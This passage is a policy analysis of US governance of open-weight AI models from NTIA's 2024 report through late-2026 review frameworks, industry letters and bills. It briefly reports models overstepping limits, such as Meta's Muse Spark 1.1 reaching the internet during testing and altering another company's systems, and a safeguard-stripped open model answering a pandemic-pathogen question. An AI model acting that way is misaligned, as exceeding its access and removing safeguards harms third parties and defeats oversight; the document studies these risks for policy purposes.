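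Davidson also compared open models with open-source software, which people had come to regard as safer because many of them could inspect it and help find bugs. Withers (2024), in *Response to NTIA Request for Comment*, had told NTIA that open-weight models share some of the benefits of open-source software but differ from it in important ways. One difference is that when maintainers correct a flaw in a program, most users want to install the new version because the flaw endangers them. If an AI model's flaw is that it helps people make weapons, those who want that help will keep the old version. Public inspection could still help developers make the next model safer, but the comparison is much weaker for deliberate misuse than for accidental faults.

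Axios asked whether the reporting requirement in Biden's order would survive a Trump administration. Davidson said he was hopeful that the approach would last because it had support in both parties. He also thought that researchers, industry and the government could build the capacity for evaluation "fairly quickly".

### Where the two sides agree and what divides them

The reactions to the report quoted here come from NTIA itself and from people who liked its conclusion, so they are a one-sided sample. MIRI, OpenAI, the Center for AI Policy and the Johns Hopkins center wrote their comments four months before the report was published. Their comments are therefore not reactions to it, but they do show which of its premises these groups accepted at the time.

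Supporters and critics agreed on a good deal. MIRI, OpenAI and the Johns Hopkins center all thought that existing models probably did not pose a catastrophic risk, or that nobody had shown they did. All three saw real benefits in open weights, particularly for research, and wanted better ways of testing models. Among the supporters, Trivedi and Meysenburg wanted rules that covered both open and closed models. Hardly anyone in this group argued in 2024 for an immediate ban on publishing weights or for leaving models unexamined forever.

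The main disagreement is over what to do when nobody knows how dangerous a model is. NTIA wanted significant evidence of risk before a restriction, while MIRI wanted confidence in a model's safety before a release. The two rules give similar answers when the evidence is good:

| What testers know about a model | Under NTIA's approach | Under MIRI's test |
|---|---|---|
| Good evidence that it is safe | Publish the weights | Publish the weights |
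| Good evidence that it is very dangerous | Consider restricting the weights | Keep the weights private |
| Too little evidence either way | Publish the weights and monitor | Keep the weights private |

NTIA believed its situation was the one in the last row. More research would move models out of that row and reduce the practical disagreement, which is one reason both sides could support better testing. But MIRI doubted that tests could ever cover everything a model might do after people modified it. If that is right, the most capable models may stay in the last row for a long time, and what happens to them will depend on the default chosen.

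Each side also fears a mistake it thinks would be irreversible. MIRI stressed that a released model stays available to anyone, however malicious or careless. Mozilla had warned NTIA that rash policies might do "irreparable damage" to the open-source AI ecosystem. Both fears have some basis, but MIRI's has more, because a release is permanent, while Congress or an agency can repeal a bad restriction, even if some companies have closed and some researchers have moved to other work by then. This is a reason to be more careful about releasing a model than about delaying it, provided that the model could do serious harm and that others would not soon publish an equivalent.

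Supporters and critics also disagreed about how much can be inferred from present evidence about later models. Public Knowledge and the Center for Democracy and Technology based their conclusions mainly on the lack of evidence that open models had added new dangers. The Johns Hopkins center accepted much of the same evidence but thought it was a poor guide to models that would be available within a few years. The improvement in models since 2024 supports the center on this point, but it does not show that the supporters were wrong about the models they were judging. Several supporters had limited their claims to the evidence available at the time.

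MIRI argued that developers should not be allowed to impose extreme risks on people who have not consented to them. Someone who holds that principle may object to a release that adds only a little to a large existing risk, and may also object to the closed models that created the rest of that risk. Supporters such as Trivedi and Meysenburg asked instead whether society as a whole gains more than it loses. Marginal risk helps answer that question, but measuring it better would not settle whether a developer is entitled to take the risk at all.

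A reader who commented on Chau's essay suggested a compromise. The reader thought NTIA's advice was sensible and that even very worried people should concede that the models of July 2024 would not cause an existential catastrophe. The reader argued that some people wanted to restrict those models mainly to set a precedent for more powerful ones, so a clear and widely accepted plan for when the government could impose restrictions would reduce the pressure to restrict models that were still harmless. NTIA kept the option of restricting weights later, but worried people had little reason to believe that anyone would use it, because there were no real thresholds and no responsible agency.

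## Whether the government monitored open models and kept to the test

In 2024 NTIA admitted that the government did "not currently have the capacity" to monitor many of the risks from foundation models or respond to them effectively. A significant part of its advice was to build that capacity, including by hiring lawyers and social scientists as well as engineers. By December 2026 the government had a team that tested models and a system for reviewing the most powerful ones before release. But it had published no thresholds of the kind NTIA described, and the review system did not cover open-weight models.

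### After Executive Order 14110

President Donald Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, the day he took office. NTIA's report had no legal force, but parts of its plan depended on the order. Biden had used the order to start a federal hiring drive, the AI Talent Surge, which NTIA wanted to continue. The reporting requirement for developers of the most powerful models, which Davidson had hoped would outlast a change of president, also ended with the order.

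A week before the revocation, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security issued its export rule on AI diffusion, which left nearly all open-weight models unrestricted. The bureau judged that the benefits of publishing weights outweighed the risks for the time being. NTIA had reached a similar conclusion, but the bureau did not use NTIA's method, since nobody had written the indicators and thresholds. Because the rule restricted so few open-weight models, its withdrawal in May 2025 made little difference to developers of such models.

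In July 2025 the Trump administration published its own policy, *America's AI Action Plan*, which came from an order Trump had signed that January. The plan left the choice between open and closed release to developers and told agencies to create a supportive environment for open models. It also told NTIA to bring people together to help small and medium-sized businesses adopt them. The plan only partly resembles NTIA's advice, because it is closer to promoting openness, the third course NTIA had considered, than to the monitoring NTIA had recommended.

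The plan kept some monitoring. It directed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the renamed US AI Safety Institute, to evaluate the most advanced models for national security risks and to study Chinese models. CAISI's work on Chinese open-weight models follows from those instructions. This work resembles the evidence gathering NTIA wanted, but its main purpose is different.

### What officials measured

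CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025, the month Moonshot released it. The tests covered cyber skills, software engineering, scientific knowledge and mathematics. CAISI found that Kimi K2 Thinking was the most capable model from a Chinese developer at the time of its release, but behind the leading American models. In April 2026 CAISI tested another open-weight model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, and estimated that it was about eight months behind the frontier.

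CAISI's eight-month figure measures how far the best public models from China trail the best from the United States, whereas NTIA's policymaking runway is the lag between closed and open models. The two gaps are similar only while the best American models are closed and the best Chinese ones are open. If an American company published the weights of a leading model, the runway would shrink to nothing, but CAISI's measure of the American lead would not change. If a Chinese company kept its best model private, CAISI's figure could fall even if the best downloadable models had not improved. In July 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute came closer to what NTIA had asked for by comparing open-weight models with closed ones directly.

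The two institutes also jointly assessed Kimi K3 that month. Moonshot had made Kimi K3 available on 16 July and planned to release its weights by 27 July. In the preliminary tests reported in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), the model performed significantly below the most recent closed models with strong cyber skills. The institutes wrote the assessment while the weights were still private, so it is an example of the early testing NTIA had in mind.

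It also shows how little testers can do on their own. Moonshot published the weights 11 days after offering the model. If Kimi K3 had turned out to be dangerous, American officials would have had no published threshold for deciding whether to act, and no power to make a Chinese company wait. A score below those of the best closed models also doesn't settle the marginal risk, because users can remove Kimi K3's safeguards.

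Progress on the outside audits NTIA had recommended came on 3 December 2026, when the chairs of Trump's AI task force and the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX agreed on deadlines for four goals of an existing accord. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) describes the accord as nonbinding. The companies are to hire external safety auditors by 31 December. The deadlines for control standards and board reviews fall in January, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026).

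NTIA had asked for this encouragement about two years and four months earlier. It may matter for open models too, because Meta and Nvidia both release weights. But a company can hire an auditor without having it test each model before the weights go online, and a company that breaks a nonbinding promise faces no legal penalty.

### The review that began in 2026

In June 2026 Trump signed Executive Order 14409. Under the order, the government asks companies to share previews of powerful new models before releasing them to the public, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. Xinhua, China's state news agency, reports in *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026) that the preview period is up to 30 days before release.

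The details are in a separate framework, which officials discussed with AI companies on 4 August. The best account of it is *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* (Ramkumar, 2026), a Wall Street Journal article based on people familiar with the matter. According to the article, the government would ask for a model only if it was closed, American, and "state-of-the-art" on cybersecurity and hacking benchmarks. Open-weight models from American companies would be exempt, and Chinese models fall outside the framework.

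Submission is voluntary, but companies have reason to comply. Ramkumar reports that industry executives thought bypassing the review was risky, particularly if someone later raised concerns about a model's safety. Ramkumar also reports that OpenAI delayed its newest models while officials finished the framework. The Commerce Department had also shown in its June licensing letter to Anthropic that it was willing to use export controls against a closed model.

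| Model | Does the government ask to test it before release? (August 2026) | Can the developer withdraw it afterwards? |
|---|---|---|
| Closed, American, state-of-the-art at hacking | Yes | Yes |
| Closed, American, less capable | No | Yes |
| Open-weight, American | No | No |
| Open-weight, Chinese | No | No |

The phrase "state-of-the-art" serves partly as a threshold, but it differs from what NTIA proposed. NTIA wanted officials to decide in advance how much of a dangerous ability would be too much. A state-of-the-art test compares a model with its rivals, so the bar rises every time someone releases a better one. A new American model as good at hacking as Claude Mythos Preview, which alarmed people in April 2026, might no longer have counted as state-of-the-art by December, although it would have been just as useful to a criminal. The moving-baseline problem therefore also affects which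 models officials look at.

Open-weight models usually trail the best closed ones by some months, so the state-of-the-art test currently matters more for them than the exemption does. If the White House dropped only the exemption, most open-weight models would still go unreviewed. To follow NTIA's approach, it would also have to set a fixed level of ability that triggers testing, and use the same level for open and closed models.

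Nobody outside the process can check how officials apply the phrase. Ramkumar's sources expected companies and the White House to interpret it differently. *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026) reported on 5 August that the White House had no plans to publish the framework. It was still unpublished on 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026) listed which models the framework covers as an open question. Some secrecy about hacking tests is sensible, because a detailed list of tasks could help attackers or let developers train for the test, but that is a poor reason to hide which kinds of model the government reviews. NTIA had recommended publishing the results of pre-release tests as far as possible.

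### Why open-weight models were left out

Without the text, outsiders have to infer the reason for the exemption. Ramkumar calls it a gap that reflects the White House's attempt to make AI safe without slowing innovation. Mark MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, wrote in Tech Policy Press on 13 August that the exemption seemed to come partly from a successful campaign by Nvidia and a new group called the Little Tech Association. They had been fighting a different proposal, by some officials, for export controls and other restrictions on Chinese open models in retaliation for the alleged copying of American closed models through distillation.

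The timing fits that account. Nvidia and others published an open letter on 24 July, and officials presented the framework with its exemption 11 days later. But the timing doesn't prove that the letter changed anyone's mind. The administration had favoured open models since at least July 2025 and may have needed little persuading.

There is also a practical explanation. The best American open-weight models were behind the best closed ones, and CAISI has a limited number of testers, so an official might reasonably have wanted them to focus on the models most likely to do something new.

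As long as American open-weight models are behind, the exemption saves the testers almost no work, because the state-of-the-art test would already exclude them. The exemption starts to matter when an American company is about to publish the weights of a model that is among the best at hacking, which is when officials would most want to test one. According to Xinhua's report, open-weight models that are exempt at first might have to undergo review later if their abilities jump. This would help if officials learned of the jump before the weights went online, but the developer is most likely to know, and it is not asked to submit the model under the framework.

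### Equal treatment in both directions

NTIA used marginal risk partly to keep restrictions on open-weight models from being "unduly stricter" than those on comparable alternatives. In 2024 people were debating whether to restrict open models, so NTIA's wording covered only the possibility that open models would be treated too strictly. By August 2026 the government was treating closed models more strictly than open ones.

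NTIA's reason rests on the idea that similar risks and benefits call for similar rules. By that reasoning, it is unfair to review a closed model but not an equally risky open one, just as it is unfair to restrict only the open one. NTIA came close to saying this when it wrote that the risks of open and closed models "should both be managed", though perhaps by different means.

Considering risk alone, the marginal-risk comparison supports taking more care with open models than with equally capable closed ones if open weights add risk, and the same care if they add none. It would support checking open models less only if open release somehow made a model safer.

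NTIA's framework also counts marginal benefits, which could change the answer. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a closed and an open model have the same abilities, and that each has a 2% chance of being dangerous in a way a test would catch. Testing delays release, so users lose 1 unit of benefit. If the closed model proves dangerous after release, its developer notices and shuts off access, limiting the harm to 10 units. Nobody can shut off access to the open model, so the harm reaches 200 units.

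- **Closed model:** testing prevents 2% × 10 = 0.2 units of expected harm and costs 1.
- **Open model:** testing prevents 2% × 200 = 4 units of expected harm and costs 1.

With these numbers, the government should test the open model and not the closed one, which is the reverse of the policy in the table. Exempting the open model would make sense only if testing cost its users more than 4 units, four times what it costs users of the closed model. That is conceivable for a small company with little money and no staff to handle the government's questions, but hard to believe of Meta or Nvidia.

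The availability of Chinese models reduces the harm that testing prevents and the loss from the delay by about the same proportion, so it does not justify the exemption either.

The example understates the risk of closed models. An AI agent that breaks into another company's computers may do its damage before the developer can react, and in 2026 several closed models did get into systems they should not have reached. That is a good reason to test closed models, though it does not make open models any easier to recall.

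The exemption also conflicts with NTIA's advice to set criteria for which models should be tested "before weights are made widely available". In August 2026 the government set criteria for testing before release but applied them only to models whose developers keep the weights private.

### The letter against "premature restrictions"

The companies that opposed restrictions in July 2026 had good arguments, but mostly against a ban. Twenty-five organisations, including Nvidia, Palantir, Meta, Microsoft, Mozilla and Hugging Face, signed the three-page letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). Chow (2026) reported in *Nvidia, Palantir, Meta warn about ‘premature restrictions’ of open-weight models* that the letter came amid growing speculation that the administration might restrict open models, partly to counter the popularity of Chinese ones.

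The signatories argued that open weights let small companies and universities build on advanced models cheaply, and keep customers from depending on one supplier. They asked policymakers to pay for shared datasets and evaluation tools, to widen access to computing power, and to avoid "premature restrictions on open models that stifle competition or drive innovation overseas". They also wanted the law to distinguish ordinary distillation, which developers use to improve and check their own models, from unlawful copying of closed ones.

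The letter's signatories accepted that a developer loses control of weights on release and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. But they argued that defenders need models as capable as the ones attackers use, and that many independent teams can find and fix more flaws than one company can. They added that closed models can fail in ways outsiders can't detect, and that relying on a few of them creates single points of failure.

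The argument about defenders is strong, given the rise in AI-assisted attacks later that year. It works best when defenders get the model first, or when they can fix their software about as fast as attackers can exploit it. With a month of testing before release, defenders would still get the same model, a little later and with some warning of what it can do. The point that closed models can fail unseen is a reason to let outsiders test them, which NTIA also wanted.

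The companies did not ask in the letter to be exempt from testing. They praised "rigorous benchmarking and evaluation", and a voluntary review is less restrictive than the prohibition they were arguing against. But they did call for protections "tied to real and demonstrated harms". That condition is harder to meet than NTIA's leading indicators, and by the time open weights met it, a restriction would usually be too late to help.

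Many of the signatories also make money from open models. Nvidia releases open-weight models and sells chips to the organisations that run them, and Meta was planning to publish the weights of its next model. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which all earn money from closed models, did not sign. These interests are a reason to examine both sides' arguments closely, but they don't show that either side is wrong.

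### The case against the exemption

MacCarthy also opposed a ban but thought the industry's campaign had "overshot its mark", because the need to reduce a model's risks does not depend on a business decision to publish the weights.

He illustrated this with two models from Meta. During cybersecurity testing, the closed model Muse Spark 1.1 reached the internet because of a mistake by the company running the tests, and it altered another company's internal systems. Meta disclosed this on 5 August, weeks after offering the model to the public. It planned to release the weights of the next version, Muse Spark 1.2. MacCarthy thought version 1.2 should not skip the testing that version 1.1 needed just because anyone could download it.

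The example illustrates the principle well but describes the framework less well. Muse Spark 1.1 came out on 9 July, before officials had finished writing the rules, and Ramkumar's sources thought Meta's closed models might not be capable enough for the rules to cover. Meta might therefore have avoided the review with either version.

MacCarthy also addressed the objection that testing an open model is pointless because users can remove the safeguards it had when it passed. He replied that people can defeat the safeguards on closed models too, through fine-tuning or distillation. This is true but not very persuasive, since removing safeguards is usually much easier with an open model. The 2024 comments from MIRI and OpenAI contain a better answer, which is for testers to modify the model as an attacker would before the developer publishes it.

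As evidence of danger, he described a test by Andrew Yoon of CivAI, a nonprofit. Yoon used a Chinese open model with its safeguards removed. He asked it how to make poliovirus in order to start a pandemic, and it answered. The test shows that the model no longer refuses, but not whether its answer was correct or more useful than what Yoon could have found elsewhere, and marginal risk depends on both.

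MacCarthy thought reviews would have little force unless the government could ban models that failed. He expected a ban to work reasonably well because people download weights from platforms like Hugging Face and run them on rented servers, and American law reaches both. He is probably right about ordinary businesses, though determined attackers would still share the files. He conceded that foreign servers and users were the main gap, and wanted the United States to close it by agreement with China. He suggested that every model, open or closed, foreign or domestic, should have to follow safety rules to enter the American market. He argued that by exempting open models, the government had given up a bargaining chip before talks that were due to begin in September 2026.

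Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026), published three days before MacCarthy's essay, raises the opposite concern, that domestic rules penalising open-weight systems would favour closed ones and hand leadership in open models to other countries. NTIA had tried to prevent this unfairness in 2024. A review that covered open and closed models at the same level of ability would avoid it, provided the paperwork did not burden small developers much more than large ones.

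In October the Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* (2026) proposed a safe harbour for open weights, on the grounds that Chinese models had become the global default. A safe harbour normally protects a company from legal trouble if it meets certain conditions, which could include a test before release. A developer would then have to provide evidence in exchange for lighter treatment, whereas the August exemption requires none.

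In a statement of its position on open-weight models, Anthropic said it feared that authoritarian governments would use powerful AI to gain permanent military superiority or to repress their own people. It considered whether the models had open weights irrelevant to this danger. The most dangerous model might be one that a company trained in secret and gave only to the Chinese military. In NTIA's terms, this is not a marginal risk of open weights, and neither restricting their publication nor exempting them would do much to reduce it.

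### Signs of a change in China

NTIA had argued that American restrictions would achieve little if other countries kept releasing similar models. In October 2026, it became less certain that they would. *A Closing Door on Open Weights?* (CNAS, 2026), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, described new draft export controls from Beijing as a potential shift away from China's long-standing support for open-weight models. Reuters had already reported that China's Commerce Ministry had called in Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai (also known as Zhipu) to discuss limiting foreign access to their most advanced models. The options went as far as barring public release.

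Moonshot was still able to publish the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in early November. Drafts can change, and Beijing may end up restricting only a few models.

If China did stop its companies from publishing their best models, American decisions would matter much more. An American restriction could keep a dangerous ability out of public hands for longer than the few months that Chinese competition now allows. The benefits of American openness would also grow, because businesses that rely on Chinese models would need a replacement. The August exemption would matter more too, because the most capable open-weight model in the world might be an American one that no official had tested.

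### Bills before Congress in December 2026

A bill advancing in Congress in early September 2026 would promote the use of American open-source models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). Promoting open models matches NTIA's third course, but the bill adds the warnings about Chinese models.

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three other proposals to regulate the most advanced models, none of which was law as of 4 December 2026. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations, and give the government power to block dangerous models.

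| Proposal | Who tests | What the government could do |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent organisations | Block dangerous models, but with no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | Refuse the approval that an advanced model would need before release |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside the companies | Set safety standards, block release, and limit how fast abilities grow |

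The FRONTIER Act was bipartisan when Representative Jay Obernolte's office announced it in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026) on 23 July, the day before the companies' letter. By December, Obernolte, a Republican, was not formally supporting Representative Lori Trahan's revised version, and the SAFE AI Act was the only one of the three bills with a Republican backer.

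Hashim and colleagues discuss the proposals as rules for advanced models, without separating open from closed. The effect on open weights would depend largely on how each bill defines the models it covers. A definition based on ability alone, which NTIA's reasoning supports, would end the August exemption, while one that copied the current framework would write it into law. Hashim and colleagues describe the MONITOR Act as in effect formalising the administration's present approach.

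Even if the rules were worded identically for open and closed models, they would burden open ones more. A regulator that approves a closed model by mistake can order the company to switch it off, but it can't undo an open release. A careful regulator would therefore ask for more evidence before approving an open model, and open developers would probably call that unequal treatment. NTIA's conditions would justify the difference if the extra risk was real, since NTIA objected only to rules that were "unduly" stricter.

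The SAFE AI Act would raise a similar difficulty by making developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. The developer of a closed model can monitor what it does and correct it. But a company that published its weights might be liable for a copy that someone else altered and ran on a private server, unless Congress limited liability to the version the company released. Without that limit, some companies might stop publishing weights altogether, even if no official had found a particular model dangerous.

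If the SAFE AI Act passed, the Commerce Secretary could almost immediately issue emergency orders to halt a model, but most of the Act's other measures would take 18 months to start. In 2026 researchers found that open-weight models were two to ten months behind closed ones. If that gap holds, people will be able to download the equivalent of today's best closed models 8 to 16 months before those measures take effect, even if Congress passes the bill now.
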